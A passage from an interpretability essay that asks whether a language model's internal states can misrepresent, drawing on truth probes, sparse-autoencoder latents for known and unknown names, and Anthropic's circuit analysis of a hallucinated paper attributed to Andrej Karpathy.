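Suppose a truth probe classifies the invented statement "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" as true. A probe with only two labels, true and false, must assign one of them to any vector it receives, even the vectors of random numbers that Dies and colleagues used as a control, which don't correspond to any sentence. If the invented statement is neither true nor false, the probe's output is a forced answer and not a misrepresentation, because there is no correct label for it to contradict. Someone who thinks that statements about nonexistent cities are false would call it a misrepresentation, so the verdict depends partly on the standard of correctness.

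A third label, "neither", makes misrepresentation possible. The vector for an invented statement would be wrong if later layers treated it as marking a true statement. A researcher could test for this by looking for invented statements that the model calls true even when "neither" is an option, then checking whether moving the vector towards "neither" changes the answer. The stability tests in the P-StaT study do not provide this evidence because they scored only true statements. The vector for a fictional statement might also correctly represent it as true in the story.

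### Features for known and unknown names

A model that has no fact to retrieve could still represent that it lacks one. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to look for such states in Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, chosen from a large set. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some latents were active almost only on the last token of known names, such as "LeBron James", and others almost only on the last token of unknown names, such as "Wilson Brown".

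They then changed these latents in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that latent's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model made up an answer about a nonexistent player.

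Strengthening the unknown-name latent also reduced attention to the name, even a known one, in later heads that normally retrieve facts about it. A false "unknown" signal could therefore be one reason a model fails to express a fact it has stored. However, the edits were about twice the length of the activation vector, so they show what the latent can do more clearly than what it does at its usual strength.

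It is less certain what the latents represent. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", the model reads the name before the word "born", so the vector at the name can't depend on that word. The vector can represent that the model recalls some facts about LeBron James, or just that the name is familiar, but not that the model can recall his date of birth.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) supports the familiarity reading. In the Bielik language models, a simple measure of the spread of activations distinguished famous names from fabricated ones but gave obscure real people and fabricated people similar scores. The signal also had almost no effect on behaviour, since only the 11-billion-parameter model ever declined to answer, and only very rarely. Under the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B consistently declined questions about 28 of 42 obscure athletes and 24 of 42 fabricated ones,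 but only 7 of 42 known ones.

### A false state about the model's own knowledge

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A set of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the question is about a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress them, and the model answers that Jordan plays basketball. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features are not suppressed, and the model apologises.

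Interventions largely supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited these features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unknown-name features alone did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The edits also usually had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

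In one of their examples, the model made an error without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, although more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

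This is a good candidate for misrepresentation. If the features represent that the model can answer the question, they were wrong, and the later layers used the incorrect information. Inhibiting the features made the representation more accurate and replaced a false answer with a refusal. Unlike the flipped discs in Othello-GPT, this state arose without intervention by the experimenters.

The diagnosis depends on what the features represent. If they represent that Karpathy's name is familiar, they were correct, and the error was in the later layers, which treated familiarity as a sign that the model could name one of his papers. The refusal after inhibition fits both explanations. A researcher could distinguish them by asking the model questions about the same person, some that it can answer and some that it can't. The features' activation should change with the question if they represent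 answerability, and stay about the same if they represent familiarity.

A false "known answer" state would explain why the model answered, but not why it named that particular paper. Anthropic's researchers consider the paper a reasonable guess, since it and Karpathy are both well known in deep learning. But the model might have stored the false claim that he wrote it, or stored the title of one of his real papers and failed to recall that title. Asking who wrote the ImageNet paper would help test for the false claim, and rephrasing the original question might bring out a real title. If repeated attempts produced only different wrong titles, the model most likely lacked the fact and also had a false state about whether it could answer.
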